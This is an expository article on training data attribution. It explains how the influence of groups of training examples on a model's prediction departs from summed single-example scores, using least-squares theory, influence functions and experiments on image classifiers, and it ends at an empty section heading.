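# Joint influence of training examples on a model's prediction: methods for attributing predictions to groups, and the evidence from image classifiers

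## What does it mean to attribute a prediction to training examples, singly or in groups?

Training data attribution traces a machine-learning model's output on one input back to the examples the model learned from. It is part of interpretability, the field that tries to explain why neural networks produce their outputs. Most early work in that field was on feature attribution, which highlights the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, that account for a prediction. According to *What is Training Data Attribution?*, a documentation page for the Quanda software library, researchers have since used training data attribution to debug models, choose datasets, trace facts to their sources, and work on machine unlearning, which means removing the effect of particular data from a trained model.

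In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang pose the question as a counterfactual, asking "what would happen if we did not have this training point". An attribution in this sense predicts the result of an experiment in which someone deletes the training example, retrains the model from scratch, and checks whether the output changes. Resemblance between images can't replace that experiment. Koh and Liang trained the last layer of an image network on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. When they ranked the training images by how much each one helped the network classify a particular picture of a fish, the fifth most helpful was a picture of a dog.

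### The outcome function and the margin

Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph of a cat "dog", and someone wants to know which training examples produced the mistake. The classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) supplied a notation that later work builds on. The photograph and the training procedure stay fixed, and only the training set varies. The outcome function f(S) is the output, a single number, that a model trained on the subset S of the training data gives for that photograph.

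The number used to represent a prediction depends on the purpose. For classifiers, Ilyas and colleagues chose the margin, which is the score (logit) that the network gives the correct class minus the highest score it gives any other class. If the correct class is "cat" and the network scores "cat" at 3.0, "dog" at 4.5 and everything else lower, the margin is −1.5. The margin is positive when the answer is correct and negative when it is wrong, and its size shows how clear-cut the decision was. Recording only whether the answer was right would discard the model's confidence, and the least-squares fits that Ilyas and colleagues had in mind work poorly with a yes-or-no variable.

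The leave-one-out effect of a training example a is f(S) − f(S without a), the margin when the model is trained on all of S minus the margin when it is retrained without a. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) traces the idea to Tukey in 1958. With this order of subtraction, a positive effect means that the example helped and a negative effect means that it did harm. For the cat photograph, the interesting examples are the harmful ones, such as a picture of a grey, pointy-eared dog whose removal might raise the margin towards zero or past it.

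The leave-group-out effect replaces the single example with a group R and equals f(S) − f(S without R). Many practical questions are about groups. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) mentions diagnosing a bad batch of data and dividing credit among the crowdworkers who wrote a dataset. Also, one image out of 50,000 usually does not determine a prediction by itself, but a fairly small group may. Ilyas and colleagues searched for small groups whose removal would make retrained models misclassify a given CIFAR-10 test photograph on average. For about half of the 300 photographs they tried, they estimated that removing 250 or fewer training images would be enough.

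### Two ways of estimating the effects

Measuring these effects directly means retraining for each one, so the compute required grows quickly even at small scale. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on more efficient attribution, measured the leave-one-out effects of just 50 training sequences on GPT2-small, a small language model. This required 2,550 models, because each of 50 random seeds (a seed fixes the random choices made in training) needed one model trained on the full data and 50 trained with a different sequence missing. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images that could be removed singly, and about 1.25 billion pairs. Practical methods therefore estimate the effects, and *Concept Influence* (2026) places those methods on a spectrum between retraining and gradients.

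Retraining becomes practical, or at least possible, when the same models can be used to answer many questions. Ilyas and colleagues drew random halves of the CIFAR-10 training set, trained a small convolutional network (ResNet-9) from scratch on each half, and recorded its margin on every test photograph. They did this 300,000 times, at 17 seconds a model. Any given training image is present in roughly 150,000 of those models' training sets and absent from the rest, so the same models can be used to study every training image's effect on every test photograph. The researchers fitted a simple predictor of the margin, with one weight per training image, and estimated the effect of removing a group by adding up its members' weights. Each weight describes the effect of including an image in training sets of half the usual size, which may differ from its effect when the other 49,999 are all present.

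Gradient methods use a trained model to estimate the effect of deleting a training example, without retraining. The classic one is the influence function, which Koh and Liang took from robust statistics. It starts with a tiny change to the example's weight in the training loss. Near the trained parameters, it approximates the loss as a quadratic, using the Hessian (the matrix of the loss's second derivatives). The reweighting shifts the minimum of this quadratic, and a single Newton step, computed from the Hessian and the example's gradient, gives the resulting change in the model's parameters. The chain rule converts that into a change in the output on the test photograph. The method then scales this change up to a full deletion, assuming that the output changes linearly with the example's weight. The derivation also assumes a strictly convex loss, which neural networks do not have. Koh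 and Liang therefore added a damping term to the Hessian, and on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits they still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, describe a tradeoff between compute and reliability. Gradient estimates take little compute but can fail on deep networks, while methods that retrain attribute more accurately but need thousands of models. Most methods of both kinds produce one score per training example and take a group's score to be the sum. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, note that a sum near zero is ambiguous, because it could mean that no member matters much or that several matter a great deal in opposite directions. A more serious problem is that the sum may be wrong. Influence functions are additive because they apply the same curvature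 to every member's gradient and extrapolate linearly. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, stress that this additivity comes from the approximation and is not a property of actual retraining.

### The interaction of a pair

To see what a sum can miss, take two training images, a and b, and hold the rest of the training data fixed. That leaves four possible training sets, and the pair interaction combines their outcomes:

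interaction = f(both) − f(a alone) − f(b alone) + f(neither)

"Alone" here means without the other member of the pair but with all the remaining training data. The interaction is zero exactly when adding a changes the output by the same amount with or without b.

Suppose that f is 1 when both images, a and b, are present and 0 otherwise. The two images are complementary, and their interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Removing either image from the full training set lowers f by 1, so the two leave-one-out effects sum to 2. Removing both lowers f from 1 to 0, so adding the leave-one-out effects gives double the true joint effect.

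Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, analyse this structure for models that must chain several facts together. In their idealised version, a model answers a query correctly only if every required piece of training data is present. They also treat the redundant case, in which any one of several interchangeable sources is enough. With two such sources, f is 1 when at least one is present, and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Removing either source alone leaves f unchanged, while removing both lowers it by 1.

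The effect of a group of two images is f(both) − f(neither). The effects of removing each image alone from the full set sum to the group's effect plus the interaction. The effects of adding each image alone to the set with neither sum to the group's effect minus the interaction. When helpful examples are redundant, the interaction is negative, so summed removal effects understate the group's effect and summed addition effects overstate it. When they are complementary, the interaction is positive and both errors are reversed.

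For harmful examples, the sign of the interaction is reversed. Two redundant harmful images have a positive interaction, because the second does less damage once the first is in the training set, while two images that do harm only in combination have a negative one. Whether redundant examples help or harm the prediction, summing the effects of removing each one alone underestimates the size of their joint effect, and summing the effects of adding each one alone overestimates it.

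| Pair | f(both) | f(one alone) | f(neither) | Interaction | Group's effect | Sum of removals | Sum of additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, complementary | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Helpful, redundant | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Harmful, complementary | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Harmful, redundant | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

Suppose the classifier that labels the cat "dog" had two near-identical pictures of the grey, pointy-eared dog in its training set. The margin is −1.5 with both pictures present, −1.3 with either one alone, and +0.5 with neither. Each picture has a leave-one-out effect of −0.2, and the two effects sum to −0.4. But the leave-group-out effect is −2.0, and removing the pair corrects the classification. Testing the training images one at a time would miss this, because each picture's effect looks negligible. Koh and colleagues describe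 the same possibility for larger clusters, where removing all the points changes the model a lot even though removing any one of them barely changes it.

Heo and colleagues write that summing scores overestimates the effect of near-duplicates, and a few pages later that it underestimates the effect of groups of similar examples. Both statements are right, because the first is about adding examples and the second is about removing them. The sign of an interaction also depends on the choice of output. Heo and colleagues use a loss, where lower is better, so a redundant helpful pair has a positive interaction in their formulas, whereas it has a negative one when the output is the margin.

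### Retraining noise

The four outcomes in the table are fixed numbers, but a real f(S) varies between training runs. Training a neural network usually starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order, so two runs on the same examples give different models. The cat photograph might get a margin of −1.5 from one seed and −0.4 from another. A shift of that size after removing a training image could come from the removal or from the new seed. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found that this noise often obscures the influence of an individual training example. Estimates of influence can also vary with the seed, as they did for existing methods in the experiments for *f-INE* (2025).

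The usual remedy is to define f(S) as an average over seeds, and every effect as a difference between such averages. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write the output of a single run as this average plus a noise term with mean zero. They then compare the variance of the output between runs on the same subset (noise) with the variance of the averages across random subsets (signal). The median ratio of noise to signal was 3.43 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.19 for the language model BERT on the QNLI task and 0.39 for the language model GPT-2 on WikiText-2. ResNet-9 is only one architecture, so other image classifiers may not be this noisy, but much of the work on attribution uses CIFAR-10.

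Averaging over n seeds divides the noise variance by n. Five seeds per subset is common, but on CIFAR-10 that still leaves noise with about 0.69 times the variance of the signal. That signal comes from exchanging a large random part of the training set, and changing one or two images will normally shift the output much less. Ilyas and colleagues trained 100 models on each subset when they wanted a reliable average. The *LoRIF* researchers reduced the noise by giving the full and reduced models within each seed the same starting weights and data order, so that some of the randomness could cancel when they subtracted one output from the other.

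Removing a training example can also change how much predictions vary between training runs, which the average doesn't show. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that depends on the data. They call the shift in the average output "mean influence", one measure among several. In a small regression problem, they found a training point whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs. For the cat photograph, removing an image with a similar effect might barely change the average margin but still change how often a new run classifies the photograph correctly.

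Interactions are harder to measure than single effects because a leave-one-out effect is a difference between two averages, while a pair interaction combines four. If the runs are independent and equally noisy, the interaction has twice the noise variance for the same number of seeds per training set. Reducing that variance to the level of a single leave-one-out effect takes four times as many runs in total.

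## Why would training examples act jointly rather than independently?

Interactions between training examples are hard to measure in a neural network because retraining is noisy, and hard to explain because the network is complex. Models simple enough to solve exactly avoid both problems, and examples interact even in the simplest of these models.

### Two copies of one example

Suppose that a model has a single parameter, t, which is also its output. The training set holds k identical examples, each with the loss (t − 1)², so every example pulls t towards 1. A penalty of 0.1t² pulls t back towards 0, as similar penalties do to the weights of many neural networks. Training minimises

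k(t − 1)² + 0.1t²

and setting the derivative to zero gives t = k/(k + 0.1).

With two copies in the training set, t is 2/2.1, or 0.952. With one copy it is 1/1.1, or 0.909, and with none it is 0. Removing one copy lowers t by 0.043, and the two leave-one-out effects sum to 0.087. But removing both lowers t by 0.952, eleven times that sum. The interaction is 0.952 − 0.909 − 0.909 + 0 = −0.866, so the copies are redundant.

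The first copy added to the training set moves t from 0 to 0.909, and the second adds only 0.043. A leave-one-out effect treats an example as the last one added, so the effect is 0.043 for each copy, and neither effect includes the first increase of 0.909. With more copies, the sum of these effects falls further short of the joint effect. For k copies, the joint effect is (k − 0.9)/0.1 times the sum, or 91 times for ten copies.

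Influence functions would do even worse. The slope of t with respect to one copy's weight is 0.1/2.1², or about 0.023, which is too small by a factor of 1.9 compared with the true leave-one-out effect. Adding the scores for the two copies gives 0.045, which is 21 times too small, because the addition introduces a further error of a factor of 11. Better single scores can correct only the factor of 1.9.

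### Removing a group from a least-squares fit

Least-squares regression has an exact solution for any number of parameters. Each training example i has a list of features and a numerical label, and the model predicts the label with a weighted sum of the features. Training picks the weights with the smallest sum of squared errors, with or without a penalty like the one above. Some notation helps to describe the result:

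- e_i is the residual of example i, its label minus the model's prediction for it.
- v_i is how far the prediction on the test input moves when the label of example i rises by 1.
- h_ij is how far the prediction on example i moves when the label of example j rises by 1.

Statisticians call the table of all the h values the hat matrix. A diagonal entry, h_ii, is example i's leverage, which measures how much the example's label affects the model's prediction for that same example. An off-diagonal entry is a cross-leverage.

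Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, derive the exact effect of removing a group R. If H_R is the part of the hat matrix that covers the members of R, and I is the identity matrix, the leave-group-out effect on the test prediction is

effect of R = v_R · (I − H_R)⁻¹ e_R

where v_R and e_R list the members' values, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

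The second list, (I − H_R)⁻¹ e_R, contains the model's errors on the members of R when it trains on none of them. Each member contributes its error times its v. For a single example, the formula reduces to v_i e_i/(1 − h_ii), where e_i/(1 − h_ii) is the error on example i after training on everything else. So a sum of exact leave-one-out effects uses the wrong errors, because each error comes from a model trained on the rest of the group.

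For each of the two copies, v is 1/2.1, or 0.476. A model trained on neither copy has an error of 1 on each, so the true joint effect is 2 × 0.476 × 1 = 0.952. A model trained on one copy has an error of 0.091 on the other, so the misleading sum is 2 × 0.476 × 0.091 = 0.087.

The formula also shows where the interaction comes from. If every cross-leverage within the group is zero, then (I − H_R)⁻¹ simply divides each residual by its own 1 − h_ii, and the leave-one-out effects add up exactly. Any interaction has to come from the off-diagonal entries. For a pair a and b with leave-one-out effects E_a and E_b, the joint effect is

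[(1 − h_aa)(1 − h_bb)(E_a + E_b) + h_ab(v_a e_b + v_b e_a)] / [(1 − h_aa)(1 − h_bb) − h_ab²]

When the cross-leverage h_ab is zero, the expression reduces to E_a + E_b. Otherwise, h_ab inflates the whole expression through the denominator and adds a term to the numerator that can have either sign.

### Masking, amplification and cancellation

Statisticians encountered this problem decades ago in regression diagnostics, the search for data points that distort a fit. They call it masking when one outlier hides the effect of another. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) cites descriptions of masking from 1980 and 1986, and proves an extreme case. The model is a straight line through the origin, and the dataset has two points that lie far out, both close to a line of slope 1. As these points move further out, the fitted slope approaches 1 whether the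 dataset includes both or only one. The effect of removing either point alone therefore shrinks to zero, while the effect of removing both approaches 1 minus the slope fitted to the remaining data. The remaining data plays the same role here as the penalty did for the two copies.

Masking can also occur when the outlying points are a finite distance away. Huang and colleagues simulated 1,000 points with a downward trend, plus a cluster of ten points far to the right and higher up. The fitted slope was 0.52 with the cluster and −0.99 without it. They used additive methods to look for ten points whose removal would make the slope negative. Influence functions and sums of exact leave-one-out effects both selected a mixture of cluster points and ordinary points. Both methods predicted that the slope would stay positive without the selected points, and refitting the line confirmed this.

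Hu and colleagues divide the problem into amplification and cancellation. Amplification means that removing a group has a much larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each example alone. They prove that, for c identical copies with leverage h, the joint effect is c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one copy. This factor is always more than c and grows without limit as h approaches 1/c. The two copies above have h = 1/2.1, so removing both has 22 times the effect of removing one, or eleven times the sum of the two single effects. Amplification here describes the effect of removal, and the copies that produce it are redundant rather than complementary.

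Cancellation means that removing a whole group changes the prediction less than removing part of it. This is expected when one member raises the prediction and another lowers it, but it can also happen when both effects have the same sign. Suppose a and b have leverages of 0.45 and 0.52 and a cross-leverage of 0.24, v is 0.3 for a and −0.4 for b, and their residuals are 0.1 and −1. Removing a alone lowers the test prediction by 0.055, and removing b alone lowers it by 0.833, but removing both lowers it by only 0.740. Once b is removed, the model's prediction on a rises by 0.5, from 0.1 below a's label to 0.4 above it. Example a previously raised the test prediction but now lowers it, so removing a as well reverses part of the drop caused by removing b.

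Hu and colleagues use both phenomena to prove that picking the examples with the largest exact leave-one-out effects can miss the most influential group. The method always succeeds if all the cross-leverages are zero, but a single non-zero cross-leverage can make it fail. The theorems show that the method fails for some labels, on a test input the researchers chose to keep the algebra simple, but not how often it fails with ordinary data.

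### From regression to classifiers

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which a classifier's training examples might interact. Redundancy typically occurs between highly correlated examples, such as two photographs with the same content. A group is synergistic (complementary) when it shapes a decision boundary, the dividing line between classes, in a way that no member could alone. The paper presents these as definitions with an intuition behind them, not as theorems.

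The boundary idea has an exact counterpart in least squares. Suppose a model uses two features of a photograph. The first is 1 for a cat's shape and −1 for a dog's, and the second is 2 if the background has grass and 0 if it doesn't. The label is 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. The training set has one cat on grass and one dog on grass, the penalty is 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights, and the test photograph shows a cat indoors.

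Trained on the cat photograph alone, the model gives the animal's shape a weight of 0.196 and the grass a weight of 0.392. It has mostly learned to associate grass with cats, and its prediction for the indoor cat is only 0.196. The prediction is the same when the model is trained on the dog photograph alone, because it then mostly learns to associate grass with dogs. When it is trained on both photographs, grass no longer separates the classes, so the weight on grass falls to zero. The weight on shape and the prediction for the indoor cat both rise to 0.952.

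| Pair | Output with both | With one | With neither | Interaction | Joint effect | Sum of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 0.952 | 0.909 | 0 | −0.866 | 0.952 | 0.087 |
| Cat and dog, both on grass | 0.952 | 0.196 | 0 | 0.560 | 0.952 | 1.513 |

The joint effect is the same for both pairs, but summing the leave-one-out effects understates it for the copies and overstates it for the cat and the dog. This is because training on one copy reduces the error on the other from 1 to 0.091, while training on the dog raises the error on the cat from 1 to 1.588, since the model then classifies anything on grass as a dog. The cross-leverage between the cat and dog photographs is only 0.018, but it has a large effect because the formula for a pair depends on its size relative to 1 − h, which is only 0.030 for each photograph.

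In this example, similar photographs with different labels are complementary. Heo and colleagues prove a related rule for their second-order estimate in logistic regression. A third suggestion is that some facts are useful only in combination, as when a question takes several steps to answer. Heidari and colleagues assume this in their all-or-nothing model, so the model isn't evidence that trained networks behave that way.

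The proofs cover least squares and a few other models with convex losses, which have a single minimum. Redundancy on removal is proven for exact duplicates in least squares, but even there, Hu and colleagues rely on intuition to extend it to clusters of similar examples. A deep network learns its own features, so removing a group may change the features as well as the weights on them, and no fixed hat matrix describes the result. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, note that leading attribution methods for networks often rest on a heuristic reduction to a convex problem. TRAK, for example, treats the network as though it were a related logistic regression. The exact cases give good reason to expect interactions in image classifiers, but we can't infer the size of those interactions from them.

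### The case for adding up

There is a strong argument that interactions, though real, are usually too small to matter. In least squares, it starts from the expansion

(I − H_R)⁻¹ = I + H_R + H_R² + …

Keeping only the first term, I, gives the sum of the influence functions. The second term adds the leverages and cross-leverages. Without a penalty, the leverages of all n training examples add up to the number of parameters, so with the number of parameters fixed, a typical leverage is proportional to 1/n. The same goes for each example's v. Removing m examples therefore gives m first-order contributions of order 1/n, which add up to order m/n, the fraction of the data removed. The second-order term has m² contributions, each of order 1/n², which add up to order (m/n)² at most. Removing 0.1% of the data should therefore produce pair effects roughly a thousandth of the size of the first-order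 effects, apart from constants.

Interactions can also come from the output. Because a loss is a curved function of the parameters, the effects of training examples on the loss need not add up even when the parameter shifts they cause do. These interactions have the same scaling. In the formula that Heo and colleagues derive, the additive part has a factor of 1/N, where N is the number of training examples, and the pairwise part has a factor of 1/N².

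Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) show in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* that, for a wide range of smooth estimators under regularity conditions, summed influence functions are accurate for every group at once, provided that the fraction removed is small. They tried the method on a randomised trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households, where the estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars per two weeks. One household had a score of 4.95, and refitting the regression without it raised the estimate to 0.4, as predicted. Removing 15 households, fewer than one in a thousand, raised the estimate to 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant positive effect.

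The microcredit example shows that influential training examples need not interact. The 15 households matter so much because their profits are extreme. The regression only compares the average profit of two arms, so each household's leverage is tiny, 1 divided by the size of its arm. The households therefore hardly interact, and adding up their scores estimates their joint effect well.

Rubinstein and Hopkins give the most precise version of the argument. They analyse logistic regression with d independent Gaussian features and n examples, when both d and the number of removed examples, k, are much smaller than √n. For a random group, they prove that the error of the summed influence functions, measured as a distance between parameter vectors, scales as

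(k^1.5 d^0.5 + k^0.5 d^1.5)/n²

up to logarithmic factors. The true shift in the parameters is itself of order √(kd)/n, since k random gradients of length about √d add up to a vector of length about √(kd), and the curvature is of order n. Dividing one by the other gives a relative error of about (k + d)/n. With 50,000 examples, 50 features and a group of 50, this comes to 0.2%, again apart from constants.

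Much of that error can be removed without adding pairwise terms. Rubinstein and Hopkins replace each influence function with a Newton step that uses the curvature left after removing that one example. They sum these steps and multiply by n/(n − k), because removing k of the n training examples at random also removes about k/n of the curvature. In their setting, the result is as accurate, up to logarithmic factors, as a Newton step computed for the whole group's removal. The guarantee covers the worst possible group of k examples as well as random ones. So one can accept that examples interact and still argue that a sum, with one correction for the group's size, is accurate enough.

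### Where the small-fraction argument fails

The argument depends on the fraction of the dataset removed, but a prediction may depend on only a small part of the dataset. Suppose the two copies belong to a training set with 49,998 other examples, none of which affects t. The two copies are then only 0.004% of the data, but the sum of their individual effects is still eleven times too small. Each copy has a leverage of 0.476 however many unrelated examples are in the training set, so the assumption that leverages shrink like 1/n is false for the examples that affect t.

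Similarity alone does not cause the failure. Suppose instead that there are 100 identical copies and someone removes only some of them:

| Copies removed, out of 100 | Joint effect divided by summed single effects |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1.10 |
| 50 | 1.98 |
| 90 | 9.8 |
| 99 | 90 |
| 100 | 991 |

Adding up individual influences works well even for exact duplicates if plenty of other copies remain, but it breaks down when the group contains most of the evidence. In least squares, the largest eigenvalue of H_R measures how much the predictions on the group depend on the group's own labels. It is close to 0 when other data largely determines those predictions, and close to 1 when some pattern in them depends almost entirely on the group's labels. The eigenvalue is about as large as the largest single leverage if the members are largely unrelated, and about as large as the sum of their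 leverages if they are nearly identical. A group of very similar examples can therefore interact strongly even when each member has low leverage.

This happened with the cluster of ten points that Huang and colleagues simulated. Given how they generated the data, each point in the cluster has a leverage of about 0.096, which is not alarming, but the ten leverages add up to about 0.96. The cluster is 1% of the dataset, but it provides almost all the information about the right-hand side of the graph.

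The theorems that support adding up individual influences exclude such cases. Rubinstein and Hopkins can give a guarantee for even the worst group because they assume independent Gaussian features, which spread the leverage evenly and leave no isolated clusters. Their condition on k and d would also require both to be well below 224 for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, and neural networks have far more parameters than that. They expect the rates for random groups to hold beyond this limit, but a set of near-duplicates is not a random group. Hu and colleagues point out that earlier, more general error bounds for summed influence functions vanish only as the removed fraction approaches zero.

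In an image classifier, how far training images act jointly depends largely on how many of them support a particular prediction. If thousands of ordinary cat pictures support the label of an ordinary test photograph, removing a few dozen at random should have a nearly additive effect. An unusual photograph may have only a handful of similar images in the training set, and Butler and colleagues report highly similar, redundant images in CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues estimated that removing a fairly small group was often enough to change a classification, which suggests that the evidence is often concentrated in a small part of the dataset. This does not show that the images interact, since removing 15 households reversed the microcredit result with hardly any interaction.

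## How well does adding up single-example scores predict what a group does?

The least-squares theory shows when summed scores must be inaccurate and when they should be accurate, but not how often each case arises in practice. To find out, researchers predict the effects of removing many different groups, retrain without each one, and compare the predicted effects with the actual ones. Most of the predictions tested come from influence functions or methods that build on them, and the derivation of influence functions shows which steps make the scores additive.

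### Two straight-line approximations

Koh and colleagues derive the influence of a whole group at once. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, and suppose that training minimises the sum of the losses on all the examples plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖². To remove a group R gradually, multiply each member's loss by 1 − t and let t rise from 0, where the group has its full weight, to 1, where it has none. At the parameters θ(t) that minimise this weighted total, the gradient is zero:

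Σ_all ∇ℓ_i(θ(t)) − t Σ_R ∇ℓ_i(θ(t)) + λθ(t) = 0

Here ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the loss on example i. Differentiating with respect to t and then setting t to 0 gives Hθ′(0) = Σ_R g_i, where H is the Hessian of the full training objective and g_i is the gradient on example i at the trained parameters. The quantity θ′(0) is the rate at which the parameters start to move as the group loses weight. The influence function assumes that they keep moving at that rate until the group is gone:

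θ(1) − θ(0) ≈ H⁻¹ Σ_R g_i

Another approximation converts this shift into a change in the output. Write ∇f for the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. Multiplying the shift by ∇f treats the output as a straight line over the whole distance. With the order of subtraction used for the leave-group-out effect, the result is

f(S) − f(S without R) ≈ −Σ_R ∇f · H⁻¹ g_i

Each example in the group contributes one term, which stays the same whichever other examples are in the group, because H, ∇f and every g_i come from the model trained on all the data.

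Retraining does not have this property. As the group loses weight, its contribution to the curvature, H_R, disappears. A Newton step that accounts for this loss uses (H − H_R)⁻¹ in place of H⁻¹. That inverse depends on the whole group, so the result is no longer a sum of one fixed term per member. In the earlier calculation, removing both copies of the example lowers the curvature from 4.2 to 0.2, which explains the entire 21-fold error of the summed influence functions.

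Influence functions also treat the output as a linear function of the parameters, which adds a separate error. Suppose the output is the square of a single parameter that starts at 1, and removing either of two examples raises the parameter by 1. Removing one example raises the output from 1 to 4. The shifts add up exactly, so removing both raises the parameter to 3 and the output to 9. The two single effects sum to 6, while the joint effect is 8. Influence functions predict 4, because they multiply the total shift of 2 by the slope at the starting point, which is also 2. Koh and colleagues therefore advise choosing an output with little curvature where possible, such as the score that a logistic regression computes before applying the loss.

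### Large groups in linear classifiers

When Koh and colleagues tested summed influence functions on groups in 2019, they expected large errors and tried to provoke them. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets of between 1,800 and 55,000 examples: hospital records, emails, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits (the MNIST collection), and sentences about chemicals and diseases. They built groups in seven ways:

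- examples that share the value of some feature
- examples whose features form a cluster
- examples whose gradients form a cluster
- random examples from one class
- random examples from any class
- examples with large positive influence on one test loss
- examples with large negative influence on one test loss

Each group contained between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. Most datasets had 1,700 groups, and the researchers retrained the model once without each group.

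They compared predicted and actual effects using Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 when two orderings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation was between 0.89 and 0.99 across the datasets and outputs. However, the predicted effects were much less accurate in size. They usually had the right sign but were too small, sometimes by a wide margin.

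The prediction was not reliably too small in one case, when the output was the test loss and removing the group lowered it. This is probably because the logistic loss is convex, so it rises faster than its tangent line predicts and falls more slowly.

The correlation was also high for groups that already existed in the data. In the data on chemicals and diseases, which simple rules had labeled, the predicted effects of removing each rule's examples ranked the rules in almost the same order as the actual effects. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs by 380 crowdworkers, the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.86 when each group was one worker's examples. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict the worker's influence on test performance.

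Influence estimates can rank groups correctly even when their magnitudes are wrong, as long as they are all too small by roughly the same factor. Koh and colleagues found that a Newton step for the whole group matched retraining closely on most of their datasets, so they could compare the influence function with the Newton step instead of with retraining. For a group of identical copies, the Newton step equals the influence estimate divided by 1 − L, where L is the total leverage of the copies, adjusted for the logistic loss. If L is 0.1 for one group and 0.2 for another, the true effects are 1.11 and 1.25 times the estimates, and the order will rarely change. But a group with an L of 0.95 has 20 times its estimated effect, so its true rank may be far higher than its estimated rank. L is this high when few of the remaining examples resemble the ones removed.

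The penalty limits how far the factor can vary. In the case of copies, the factor cannot exceed 1 + σ/λ, where σ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian without the penalty. With a strong penalty, every group's factor is close to 1. In the experiments the penalty was weak enough for the factor to vary widely, yet the groups lay close to a single curve. The theory therefore explains how a ranking can be preserved, but not why it was on these datasets. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which the ranking is not preserved, using the Newton step in place of retraining. They chose particular pairs from 120 artificial examples in 60 dimensions, along with a particular test input. For some of these pairs, the influence function and the Newton step gave effects of opposite sign.

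The range of group sizes may have made a high correlation easier to reach. The largest groups were 100 times the size of the smallest, and larger groups tend to have larger effects, so a rough estimate could get much of the ranking right. Koh and colleagues partly guarded against this by including small groups with both high and low average influence. The evidence is also limited to models that are linear in their features, including the image models. Koh and colleagues left open whether the results would carry over to neural networks.

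### The same estimates in deep networks

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) reported preliminary evidence that summed influence functions can predict group effects poorly. For a small network that classifies flowers from a few measurements, the sums predicted the effects of small groups well but those of larger groups badly. For ResNet-18, a deep image network, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was low at every group size they tried, ranging from 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

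The single-example scores were also inaccurate, so these numbers can't be read as a measurement of interactions. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the rank correlation between estimated and actual leave-one-out effects was 0.11 over a set of test images. Adding up scores this inaccurate would predict group effects poorly even if the true effects added up perfectly.

Single-example scores were also less accurate in deeper networks. On MNIST, for the test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation fell from 0.87 for a small convolutional network to 0.22 for ResNet-50. Basu and colleagues attribute part of the decline to the sharper curvature of deeper networks' losses, and part to the approximations used to multiply by the inverse Hessian, because the Hessian is too large to compute.

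The actual effects in these experiments were also uncertain. To save compute, Basu and colleagues continued training the original network without the removed data for a small fraction of the original steps, instead of retraining from scratch. Checks on smaller models suggested that this made little difference. But on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, two more passes through the complete training set reduced the loss on one test image by 0.679, although nothing had been removed. A shift of that size could easily hide the effect of one image. Basu and colleagues suggested that measuring the effects of groups might give a more reliable standard for such large models.

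### The linear datamodeling score

Later researchers mostly test additive methods with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures how well summed scores rank random subsets of the training data. For each subset, they retrain the model, record its output on a test input, and add up the scores of the examples in the subset. The LDS for that test input is the rank correlation between the outputs and the sums. Some researchers instead sum the scores of the examples they removed and reverse the sign. *Daunce* (2025) notes that the LDS is based on the assumption that influence is additive.

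Suppose four training images, a, b, c and d, have scores of 0.6, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.5, and each training subset contains two of them.

| Images kept | Sum of scores | Margin after retraining | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |
| a and c | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2 | 2 |
| b and c | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3 | 4 |
| a and d | 0.1 | 0.7 | 4 | 3 |
| b and d | −0.2 | −0.5 | 5 | 5 |
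| c and d | −0.6 | −0.9 | 6 | 6 |

Two subsets have swapped places, and each is off by one rank. The squared differences in rank therefore sum to D = 2. With n = 6 subsets, the rank correlation is

1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94

Multiplying all four scores by 100 would leave the LDS at 0.94, because the LDS depends only on order. It therefore can't detect the kind of underestimation Koh and colleagues found.

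A real test needs many more models. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) used 100 random subsets, averaged the output over 5 to 100 training runs for each, and then averaged the LDS over many test inputs.

### From TRAK to MAGIC

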